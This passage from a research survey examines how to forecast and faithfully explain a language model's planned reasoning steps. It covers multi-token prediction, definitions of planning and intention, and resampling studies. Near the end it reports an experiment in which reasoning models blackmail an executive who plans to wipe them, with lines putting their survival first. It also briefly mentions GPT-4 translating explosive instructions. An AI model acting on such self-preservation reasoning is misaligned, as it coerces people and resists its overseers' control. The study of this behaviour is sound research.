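Teacher forcing can teach a model to avoid looking ahead. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies a puzzle in which several arms lead out from a start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the choice of arm needs foresight. After that, the training text supplies each previous node, so the model can find the next one by looking up a single connection. Models learn this shortcut and then choose the arm no better than chance. Frydenlund made the puzzle learnable with ordinary next-token training through small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier nodes. This shows that next-token training doesn't rule out foresight, although the changes worked less well on larger graphs.

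### A single reward, and replies from outside

Reinforcement learning on final answers gives a language model a true Q-value, because it rewards text that the model wrote itself. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the Q-value is the probability that the model will end with a correct answer. Splitting the Q-value by time gives the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer at each future step.

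Suppose a prefix leads to the right answer 25% of the time, and the traces run for another 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (these figures and those in the next example are invented). A 100-step vector would put the whole 0.25 in its tail. A vector long enough for the whole trace would show a low hump somewhere after step 2,000. From it, a reader could learn how likely the model is to succeed and roughly when it will finish, but nothing about multiplying or subtracting.

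Comparing two possible next tokens might be more useful. The vectors might show, for example, that writing "Wait" instead of "So" raises the chance of success from 25% to 30% and delays the end by 400 tokens. This would help to explain why training had favoured "Wait", but not what the model does with the extra tokens. Showing that requires a forecast about tokens or events, which a person has to choose.

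Tools add another difficulty. Many models can pause a trace to run a search or a program, and the reply then becomes part of the prefix. The model doesn't write those tokens, so at those positions the recursion needs the tool's distribution, $e(u \mid x)$, in place of $p(u \mid x)$:

$$m_k(v \mid x) = \sum_u e(u \mid x)\, m_{k-1}(v \mid x, u)$$

The probabilities a model assigns to a tool's reply may be badly wrong. Suppose an assistant checks whether a shop has a pen in stock, and will apologise if it doesn't. The pen is out of stock in 30% of cases, but the model gives that reply a probability of only 5%. The chance of an apology is then 30% under the true distribution and 5% under the model's. Readers need the first figure to know what will happen and the second to know what the model predicts, much as Yau and colleagues needed their blackjack agent's mistaken odds to explain its caution.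 The two figures can also differ for a game agent, but not for a model that writes its whole trace without tools, since it has no outside events to predict.

### Sentences as the unit

Token-by-token forecasts become less sharp as wording varies, and wording can vary at many points in a long trace. Grouping steps, as TRD does, helps a little. If each group covers ten tokens, "39" falls in the first group whether or not the model writes "pens". But fixed groups cut across sentences, and an extra phrase can still push a reasoning step into the next group.

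Using whole sentences avoids this. If $c$ is a type of step, such as a subtraction, and $s$ is a sentence that the model might write next, the recursion keeps the same form:

$$M_1(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \text{ of type } c} P(s \mid x)$$

$$M_k(c \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, M_{k-1}(c \mid x, s)$$

$P(s \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the sentence. With either wording of the pen problem, the subtraction now comes in the second sentence. The forecast "a subtraction, one sentence from now" is also much closer to what a person would call a planned step than a probability for "−" at step 4 is.

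The drawback is that someone has to define the types. A mathematical trace can contain checks, restatements, abandoned attempts and several operations in one line, so two reasonable people may divide it differently. A program that labels the sentences will add its own errors. The sums also have to be estimated from samples or with a trained predictor, because no one can list every possible sentence.

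One existing training method makes a model state a later sentence and its position. *Looking beyond the next token* describes Trelawney, which copies part of a training text to an earlier point and places it between two special markers. The inserted text can begin with a phrase such as "I want the [k]th sentence from here to be", followed by the sentence itself. After training, a user can insert the opening marker at any point and let the model generate its own goal.

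Such a goal reads like a temporal explanation, but it also becomes part of the prefix and affects what follows. On a puzzle like Frydenlund's, with two arms and a path length of 10, one Trelawney model found the correct path 50% of the time when it wrote the path directly and 91% of the time when it wrote a goal first. The written goal evidently helped the model find the correct path, so it would be a poor guide to what the model would have written without it.

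### Multi-token prediction

The nearest existing machinery to Towers's proposal is *multi-token prediction*, a way of training a model to predict several future tokens at once. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model several prediction heads, small networks at the end of a shared stack of layers. The first head predicts the next token as usual, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. With $n$ heads, training minimises

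$$L = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $P_i$ is the output of head $i$. In the simplest way of generating text, the program uses the first head and discards the others.

This loss is closely connected to the recursion. It is lowest when each head's probabilities match how often each token occurs at that distance. If the training text came from the model itself, the ideal output of head $k$ would be exactly $m_k$. Pretraining text comes from elsewhere, so the head learns what tends to come $k$ tokens later in that text, which may not be what this model would write.

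The heads also have the "red bus" problem. As *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) explains, each head predicts its token independently, so the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities the heads assign to its tokens. Each further token needs another head, so the number of added parameters grows in proportion to the number of tokens predicted.

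Heads so far have predicted only a short way ahead. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained a small model with 16 heads and found that the loss rose with each step of distance. They take this as a sign that predicting exact positions is too difficult to be a good training task. Part of the rise is unavoidable, however, because text further ahead is less certain even to a perfect forecaster.

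Their alternative, *token order prediction*, comes closer to predicting when a token will appear. A single extra head scores every token in the vocabulary by how soon it next occurs. If a token next occurs $d$ steps ahead, within a window of $W$ steps, its target score is $W - d$, and tokens that don't occur in the window get no score. A softmax turns these scores into weights for the loss. If the upcoming tokens are all different and the window is long, the next token gets a weight of about 0.63, the second 0.23, the third 0.09 and the tenth less than 0.0001.

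Such a score would be hard to interpret as an explanation. When the future is uncertain, the best output for a token is the average of its weights across the possible futures, which mixes how soon the token may come with how likely it is to come at all. A token that is certain to come third would score about the same as one with a 37% chance of coming second. Zuhri and colleagues point out that the output isn't a probability distribution. Because the weights fall rapidly, anything more than a few tokens away also has almost no effect on training.

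They designed the head to improve training, and they remove it before the model is used. The head often improved training. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 24.3% for ordinary training and 23.4% for multi-token prediction. On the mathematics test MATH, it scored 20.4%, slightly below the 21.7% for ordinary training. They didn't test whether a person can learn anything useful from the ranking about what the model will write.

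### Which model an added head explains

Training the heads together with the rest of the model changes what its shared layers learn. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models with and without extra heads, then generated text from all of them in the ordinary way, using only the first head, so any difference had to come from the shared layers. On a puzzle with two paths of five nodes, ordinary training reached 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while training with one extra head reached 100%. On 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens at a time. The gain was much smaller on Countdown, an arithmetic game, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

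Huang and colleagues also examined how a simplified two-layer model solved the path puzzle. After multi-token training, its first layer attended to the end node and its second layer traced the path backwards from there. The model with ordinary training showed no such pattern. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) likewise finds, in a theoretical analysis of a simplified model, that the multi-token loss shapes the shared layers as well as the added ones. So a developer who retrains a model with extra heads to see its plans may create plans that the original didn't have. This is a serious problem if the aim is to explain the original model, but not if people will use the retrained one, since that is the model they want explained.

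Freezing the original weights and training only the heads leaves the model unchanged but makes the forecasts less accurate. Mehra and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on German-to-English translation. The true second token was among the extra head's top five guesses 61% of the time, compared with 78% when they calculated the second-step forecast from an ordinary model's own probabilities. Training the shared layers along with the heads raised the heads' figure only to 67%. They had fine-tuned the ordinary model on translation but not the frozen one, so those two figures aren't fully comparable. They attribute the gap to specialisation, because the layers of larger models determine the next token early and have probably discarded information about later ones.

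The exact calculation runs the model again on each possible longer prefix, so it includes computation that the model hasn't yet done at the present step, whereas a head uses only the hidden states that exist now. A model's probabilities can therefore imply much about step 2 that can't be recovered from its hidden states at step 0, and a correct forecast of step 2 doesn't necessarily correspond to anything the model already represents.

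In a related study, *Future Token Prediction*, Walker (2024) trained a model so that a small three-layer network could predict the next eight tokens from a single hidden state. Similar networks attached to a frozen ordinary model predicted later tokens considerably less well. Training for the forecast had put more information about the future into the hidden states. Researchers building a new model can use this kind of training, but it does little to help explain existing models.

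Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) probably made the best attempt to forecast an unchanged model's text, in *Your LLM Knows the Future*. They added eight placeholder tokens to the end of the prefix and trained the system to fill them with the coming text. They froze the original weights of the model, Tulu3-8B, and added small sets of weights, called adapters, that were active only at the placeholders, so the ordinary next-token output stayed exactly the same. Part of the training pulled the hidden state at each placeholder towards the one the original model produces when it reaches that point in the text. Another small network took the previous token into account when choosing each forecast token, which made combinations like "red bus" less likely.

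The original model then checked the forecasts, and the system kept them up to the first token that differed from what the model would have written. The system produced an average of 5.2 tokens per step on grade-school mathematics problems and 5.4 on programming problems, out of a possible 9. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, it produced 1.9. Each step's count includes the ordinary next token, so the mathematics result amounts to about four correct forecasts per step. After "4 × 12 =", that would be enough to reach "48. 48 − 9", which includes the subtraction but not its result.

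Samragh and colleagues conclude that ordinary models already contain substantial knowledge about future tokens. Their strongest support is that even the smallest adapters they tried gave a reasonable speedup. They also show that a model not trained to use the placeholders ranks the correct future tokens within its top 200 there, but their example is the prompt "what is two plus two?", and much of the expected reply, "two plus two equals four", repeats the prompt. Each placeholder also passes through every layer, which adds computation that the original model doesn't perform when it writes the next token. The system's predictions may therefore come partly from information already in the hidden states and partly from this extra computation.

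## What a faithful account of planned steps requires

Samragh and colleagues' system often predicted a model's next few tokens correctly, but a correct prediction doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrives at them. To judge whether an account of planned steps is faithful, we need to know exactly what it means and which observations would disprove it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

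Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from *plausibility* because people often confuse the two. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose developers train a model on human-written explanations, then use it to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the other model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a program's prediction that someone will reoffend will believe the convincing explanation that comes with it.

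"The model multiplied first so that it could subtract afterwards" sounds plausible as an explanation of the pen problem however the model solved it, because a person would solve it that way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use people's judgements of an explanation. They also reject tests of how well people perform with an explanation's help. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. By the same argument, Towers's survey about Ms Pacman agents measured how useful his explanations were, so its results aren't evidence about whether they were faithful.

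Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a method designed to be faithful must still be tested for faithfulness. The same caution applies to TRD's vectors.

### Five standards and their tests

An account might read: "The model will probably subtract 9 in the next sentence, and it is multiplying now in order to do so." This account makes several claims, and each needs a test that could refute it.

| Standard | What must be true | Test |
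|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The stated probabilities match how often each continuation occurs | Sample many continuations and count |
| Representation | The hidden states contain the predicted step when someone gives the account | Try to read it from them, and compare with a predictor that sees only the text |
| Effect on the later step | The representation causes that step | Change the representation and see whether the later step changes |
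| Effect on the steps between | The representation also shapes what the model writes first | Make the same change and look at the steps in between |
| Persistence | The plan stays in use, or changes for a reason | Add relevant and irrelevant facts partway through |

Prediction requires *calibrated* probabilities, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. For a single prefix, we can check this by sampling continuations. If an account gives a 70% probability that the answer will be King Charles, but he is the answer in only 400 of 1,000 continuations, the account is wrong. Across many prefixes, calibration isn't enough. If half the traces in a collection contain a subtraction, a forecaster that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless because it doesn't distinguish the prefixes that lead to a subtraction from those that don't.

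Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related measure, *fidelity*, for explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as a list of rules. Fidelity is how often the explanation and the model reach the same decision. They trace it to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which they report but don't defend. The pen problem suggests that this assumption is false, since a model that plans its subtraction and a model that doesn't could write identical traces.

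A forecaster can also be right when the model has planned nothing. Proofs usually reach a line that begins with "therefore", so anyone can predict one from the opening line, even if the hidden states there contain nothing about it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The task needs no planning, yet a *probe*, a small predictor trained to read a chosen fact from hidden states, could probably forecast many of the later numbers. A successful probe may have learned only to continue the sequence from the current number, so the test needs a comparison with a text-only predictor. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a different one might succeed.

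Even when a hidden state contains a fact, the model may never use it. Ma and Rui (2026) explain in *Where's the Plan?* that, in a rhyming couplet, the hidden state at the end of the first line may contain information about the rhyme only because the computation there draws on the line's last word. When the model later produces the rhyme, it may get this information directly from that word instead of from that hidden state. Their experiments suggest that most of the models they tested do this.

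A representation can also cause a later word without affecting the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen consider the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would write "is" next either way. In the pen problem, an early representation of subtraction could likewise cause the subtraction without influencing the multiplication, and the words "in order to" would then be false.

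Finally, a representation can shape the steps leading up to the planned one without staying in use. It might lead the model to write "First find the total, then take away 9", and the model could then follow that sentence without using the hidden state again. The model also can't edit a plan held at an earlier position, because the hidden states there stay the same as the text grows. It can only form another representation later and use that one instead. A test of persistence could insert a line halfway through the trace. Inserting "He kept the 9 pens after all" should remove the subtraction, but an irrelevant line such as "The pens are blue" should not.

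An account can also meet the later standards and fail the first. It may correctly identify a plan but still predict badly if random sampling often makes the text depart from that plan.

### What researchers count as planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation of some property of a later token, called the goal token. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to produce the tokens in between. The paper counts planning as successful if the representation helps cause the goal token and if the tokens in between make the goal token more likely. Planning is implicit if the representation is in the hidden states, and explicit if the model writes it out.

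Hanna and Ameisen use the same two terms but define them more strictly. They count a representation as forward planning only if it causes a token beyond the next one, and they call it latent planning only if there is backward planning as well. They object to earlier studies that treated being able to read a later topic or word from hidden states as evidence of planning.

Ma and Rui distinguish two weaker notions. A hidden state is a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the later rhyme from it much better than from hidden states at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing it with the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme pushes the output towards that rhyme.

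| Source | Term | Represents the later output | Causes it | Shapes the steps between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Forward planning | Required | Only if "successful" | Not required |
| Maar and colleagues | Backward planning | Required | Not required | Required |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Forward planning | Required | Required | Not required |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Latent planning | Required | Required | Required |
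| Ma and Rui | Planning-compatible representation | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ma and Rui | Causally active planning site | Not tested directly | Required | Not required |

The last row matters for reasoning traces. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", replacing the hidden state at that word can change the rhyme by changing the word the model has to rhyme with, without altering any representation of "night". Similarly, replacing the hidden state at "9" in the pen question could change the final answer even if that state didn't represent a subtraction. A causal effect at an early position is evidence of a plan only if the hidden state contains the later step, and not just the information the model will later use to derive it.

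Of these definitions, Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning is the best for temporal explanations because it comes closest to what "in order to" means. None of them covers calibrated prediction or persistence.

One of the tests also needs care outside poetry. Maar and colleagues test whether the words of a line lead up to its rhyme by removing the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then letting the model supply a new ending. If the model still tends to choose the right rhyme, the remaining words have made that rhyme more likely. Applied to reasoning traces, this test would indicate planning almost everywhere, because the steps of a calculation determine its result. Given only "48 − 9 =", a competent model will write 39 whether or not it represented 39 in advance in the original run. It would be more informative to change the representation and check whether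 the steps themselves change.

### Whether to call it intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three ways philosophers use "intention": for intending to do something in the future, for the intention with which someone acts, and for acting intentionally. "The model intends to subtract" is an example of the first use, and "it is multiplying with the intention of subtracting" is an example of the second.

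In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention for the future as a commitment. His example is his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. He then has to work out how to get to the airport, and his plans rule out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting a friend then. He won't keep reconsidering whether to fly, and when the time comes, the intention will normally control what he does. People need such commitments because deliberation takes time and they have to coordinate their actions.

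Bratman (1984) shows in *Two Faces of Intention* how intending differs from aiming. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. But the player can't rationally intend to hit each target, since a person's intentions have to be achievable together, given their beliefs. By this standard, hidden states that make both factoring and the quadratic formula more likely don't amount to an intention to use either method. A commitment to factoring would have to rule out the formula and lead the model to look for factors.

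This demanding sense is useful in practice because a reader can rely on a model's commitment to factoring in a way they can't rely on a 60% forecast that it will factor. But one of Bratman's reasons for stable intentions applies only partly to language models. Reconsidering a plan takes a person extra time, whereas a model runs through all its layers for every token whether or not it keeps its plan. Each run can do only a limited amount of computation, though, so reusing an earlier result may still free capacity for something else. Bratman contrasts his view with that of Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best at the moment. Davidson's description would better fit a model that recomputes its preferred next step at every token.

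Bratman's account also complicates the persistence test. Someone who learns that a plan has become impossible has to reconsider it, but someone who finds that theatre tickets cost more than expected may reasonably go ahead, even if reconsidering would have led to a different choice. A plan that survives some contrary evidence isn't necessarily faulty, so the test should use clear cases, like the pens that he kept after all. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) made this idea precise enough to specify artificial agents by stating when an agent can drop a goal. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) adds a norm for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them, which may also be common in models.

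Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. Leaving out a refinement for outcomes that an agent intends only in some circumstances, the condition is

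$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's policy $\pi$, and the right side is the expected utility of an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ when the outcomes $Y$ are fixed at the values $\pi$ would have produced. $Y$ must contain only necessary outcomes, which excludes side effects.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 100 to him and the garage 30 (the figures are invented). Burning the garage gives him 70, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were guaranteed the money either way, leaving the garage alone would give him 100 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intends to get the money. If only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and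 he would still burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

This definition gives "in order to" an exact meaning, and a behavioural version of it can be tested without access to hidden states. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximises expected utility under every change to its environment and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention.

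However, the extra sentence also makes advice about aspirin a more likely reply for any model that has learned how such conversations go. In a clearer example of theirs, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the message named C-4, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless. They also say it is unclear how far language models meet the definition's assumptions.

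The pen problem allows a similar test. If the model skips the multiplication when the question states that there are 48 pens, it presumably multiplied in the original problem to get the total. But a model that had learned not to recalculate a given total would also skip the multiplication, even without representing the subtraction in advance.

Someone deciding only whether to let a model continue may not need any of this. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe a measure that builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work and attributes goals to an agent according to how well those goals predict its behaviour. On this view, if a calibrated forecast gives a 90% chance that the model will delete a file within ten sentences, the operator can stop it without knowing anything about its hidden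 states. Anyone who can sample from the model can check such forecasts, and people attribute intentions to one another on much the same basis.

Philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe also explain intention without a separate mental state, but for a different reason. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to doing so. A model halfway through the pen problem might count as subtracting in this loose sense. But the encyclopedia raises the case of someone who means to walk home by the shortest route and has taken a wrong turn. It is hard to explain how that walk is aimed at the shortest route without mentioning the intention. A trace with a wrong step in the middle raises the same problem.

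The deflationary view is right for many practical decisions, but forecasts based on past behaviour can fail when circumstances change. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong internal goals could behave well when that is useful to it. A deflationist can reply by requiring forecasts to hold for altered prompts too, which brings the view close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. Even then, forecasting that the model will subtract can't explain why it multiplied.

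"Plan" is therefore usually a safer word than "intention" for language models. "Intends" is acceptable shorthand for latent planning, but it is misleading when readers take it to imply a commitment that nobody has tested for.

### How much an account may leave out

No readable account of a step could list every number that contributed to it. Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation as an approximation that necessarily loses information, so there will always be inputs where it departs from the model's reasoning. They propose grading how faithful explanations are, either for each model and task or for each type of input, instead of requiring perfect faithfulness. For example, an account might be faithful enough for short arithmetic problems but not for long proofs.

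Two existing measures for explanations that highlight parts of the input would also suit plans. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's behaviour changes when the highlighted parts are removed, and *sufficiency* is how well those parts alone reproduce the behaviour. If removing the representation named in an account lowers the chance of a subtraction only from 90% to 85%, either the account has missed most of what produces the subtraction or the model can easily recompute the need for it from the question. A fall to 20% would suggest that the account has found the main cause.

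In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good and values the tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough. An account that mentions only her kindness is true but leaves out reasons without which she would have kept the money. It can omit the charity's newsletter because that is only a side effect of giving. An account of planned steps should likewise include any cause without which the step would have been different, and any alternative that is still likely. If a model is equally likely to factor an equation or use the formula, mentioning only factoring would be misleading, even if the model has partly prepared for it.

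How detailed an explanation should be depends on the test. "The model will do some arithmetic" is almost always true of a mathematical trace, so it tells a reader very little, while "the model plans to write 48 − 9" needs evidence about those particular numbers. Maar and colleagues similarly distinguish planning for a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", from planning for a specific word. If changing a hidden state moves a line from one rhyme family to another but doesn't determine its last word, the evidence supports a plan for the rhyme but not for a particular word such as "light".

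## Predicting the rest of a trace from outside: repeated sampling and trained forecasters

The most direct way to find out what a language model will probably do next is to stop it partway through a trace and let it continue from the same point many times. This requires no access to its hidden states, and it estimates the later-step recursions that are too large to calculate exactly.

### From continuations to a timeline

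Suppose a model has read the pen problem and written only "Let's work through this." A program saves that prefix and samples 100 continuations, each running to the final answer. Another program splits the continuations into sentences, labels each sentence by type, and records where each type of step first appears. The counts might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Step | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Later | Never |
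|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 85 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtraction | 4 | 78 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Check of the result | 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 80 |

Dividing the counts by 100 gives a timeline of probabilities. The model will probably multiply in the next sentence and subtract in the one after, and there is about a 20% chance that it will check its result. Unlike separate forecasts for each position, whole sampled continuations also show which steps occur together, so one could count, for example, how often a check follows a wrong product.

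The precision depends on the number of samples. If an event has probability $p$ and there are $n$ independent samples, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a check appears in 20 of 100 sampled continuations, the estimated probability is 0.2 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$, so the true probability is probably between about 0.12 and 0.28. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Rare events are even harder to estimate. If a model would delete a file in 1% of its continuations, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples would all miss the deletion.

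Sampling 100 continuations of one prefix takes 500,000 tokens if an average of 5,000 tokens remain, which is practical for an occasional question. Repeating this at each of 200 sentences takes 200 × 100 × 5,000, or 100 million tokens. The trace would be about 10,000 tokens long, so explaining it this way takes as many tokens as generating it 10,000 times.

### Where the outcome changes

Bigelow and colleagues did an early analysis of this kind in 2024, going through one GPT-3.5 response to each question token by token. At each position they considered up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and had a second model extract the final answers. They weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens leading to them, which gave a distribution over final answers at every position. Analysing each response took about a million tokens, or $2, so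 they used only about 30 questions for most of their seven tasks.

In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34. The model then wrote, falsely, that the actress born on June 19, 1972, was Mia Sara, and the probability concentrated on her name. Some changes came at less obvious places, as in an arithmetic problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in the answer distribution in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on the general knowledge test MMLU, and none on a simple coin-flipping task.

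A forecast made at the start of a response can therefore go out of date quickly. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing a response without sampling a token that would have greatly changed the distribution of answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

With 30 samples, some of the movement from one token to the next is noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and new coauthors took 1,000 samples at each token for two questions, and the curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes only at a few forking points. They also analysed 100 questions with each of two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 samples at each token or sentence. This took 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per response. As the number of samples grew, the differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as the standard error formula predicts, so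 most of the jitter came from sampling rather than from the model changing course.

Smooth curves can be estimated with fewer samples. The researchers located the forking points statistically and, between those points, pooled the answers from neighbouring positions. When they sampled at every fourth token, 30 pooled samples were about as accurate as 100 unpooled ones. But pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, and sampling at every sixteenth token effectively missed forks. The method therefore saves the most samples away from forks, although readers most need accurate forecasts near them.

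### Measuring what one sentence does

Repeated sampling can also show what a particular sentence leads to. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They discarded replacements that meant nearly the same as the original, judging this by a program that turns sentences into vectors and compares them. Finally, they compared the final answers:

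$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer when the trace keeps sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when a sufficiently different sentence $T_i$ replaces it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution and grows as their distributions move apart. If the model answers 39 in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 60% without it, and gives the same wrong answer in all the others, the importance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. This number doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt, so "it raises the chance of 39 from 60% to 90%" is a better explanation.

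This is close to a randomised experiment. The prefix fixes everything the model has computed before the sentence, so continuations from the same prefix begin to differ only through random sampling. Apart from sampling error, any difference in the answers must come from the sampled sentence, including its wording as well as its meaning.

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so fully analysing one takes about 30 million tokens if the continuations are about as long as the text they replace. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than calculations or recalled facts.

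One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the wrong answer, 20, because it counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits and overlooked the leading zero. Its chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Bogdan and colleagues also interrupted the model at each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. This method takes less compute, but it missed the importance of sentence 13 because the decision leads to the right answer only after the model has done the conversion.

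For temporal explanations, the effect of a sentence on later steps matters more than its effect on the answer. Bogdan and colleagues measure it as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{effect}(S_i \to F) = P(F \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

$F$ is a later sentence, and it counts as appearing if the continuation contains a sentence with nearly the same meaning. In a problem about printing page numbers, the model wrote that it would count the 4s in the units place, which raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. Later the model calculated a difference of 89, which raised the probabilities of six sentences of doubt or checking by 0.16 to 0.28. We wouldn't say that the model calculated the difference in order to doubt it, so a step's effect on later steps isn't enough to show its purpose.

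The method also has trouble when the earlier text almost forces the next calculation, because few replacements then differ from the original. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten such replacements are unreliable. Comparing sentences by their vectors may also fail to distinguish "48 − 9" from "48 + 9", which look alike but are different steps.

### Sentences that come back

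A model can also restate an idea after the experimenter has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how many times they had to resample before a sentence's content stayed out of the trace, and called this count the sentence's resilience. They then measured the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

They applied this to four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI assistant at a company learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Some traces contained statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after only one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted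 to blackmail, even though a reader would naturally take them as the reason for it. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

The result for self-preservation is convincing as a claim about those sentences. But the threat of being wiped could still have influenced the model without appearing in the text, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that measurements taken from outside can't determine whether it did. The result for plans is weaker than it looks because some of the measured effect comes from how the continuations are selected. A trace that ends in blackmail will usually mention the plan somewhere, so keeping only continuations that never mention it also removes most of those that end in blackmail.

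Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of putting a sentence into a trace: inserting one from elsewhere, such as a handwritten expression of doubt, and sampling from the model until it produced one with the desired meaning. Inserted sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while some sampled sentences stopped it completely. The immediate effects differed less. In blackmail cases, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines 65% of the time and sampled ones 67%, but the model ignored 25% of the handwritten sentences and only 11% of the sampled ones.

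This complicates the persistence test that inserts "He kept the 9 pens after all" into the pen problem. If the model still subtracts, it may be sticking to a plan or may be ignoring a sentence it would never have written there. A natural replacement is difficult to sample here because the line contradicts the question.

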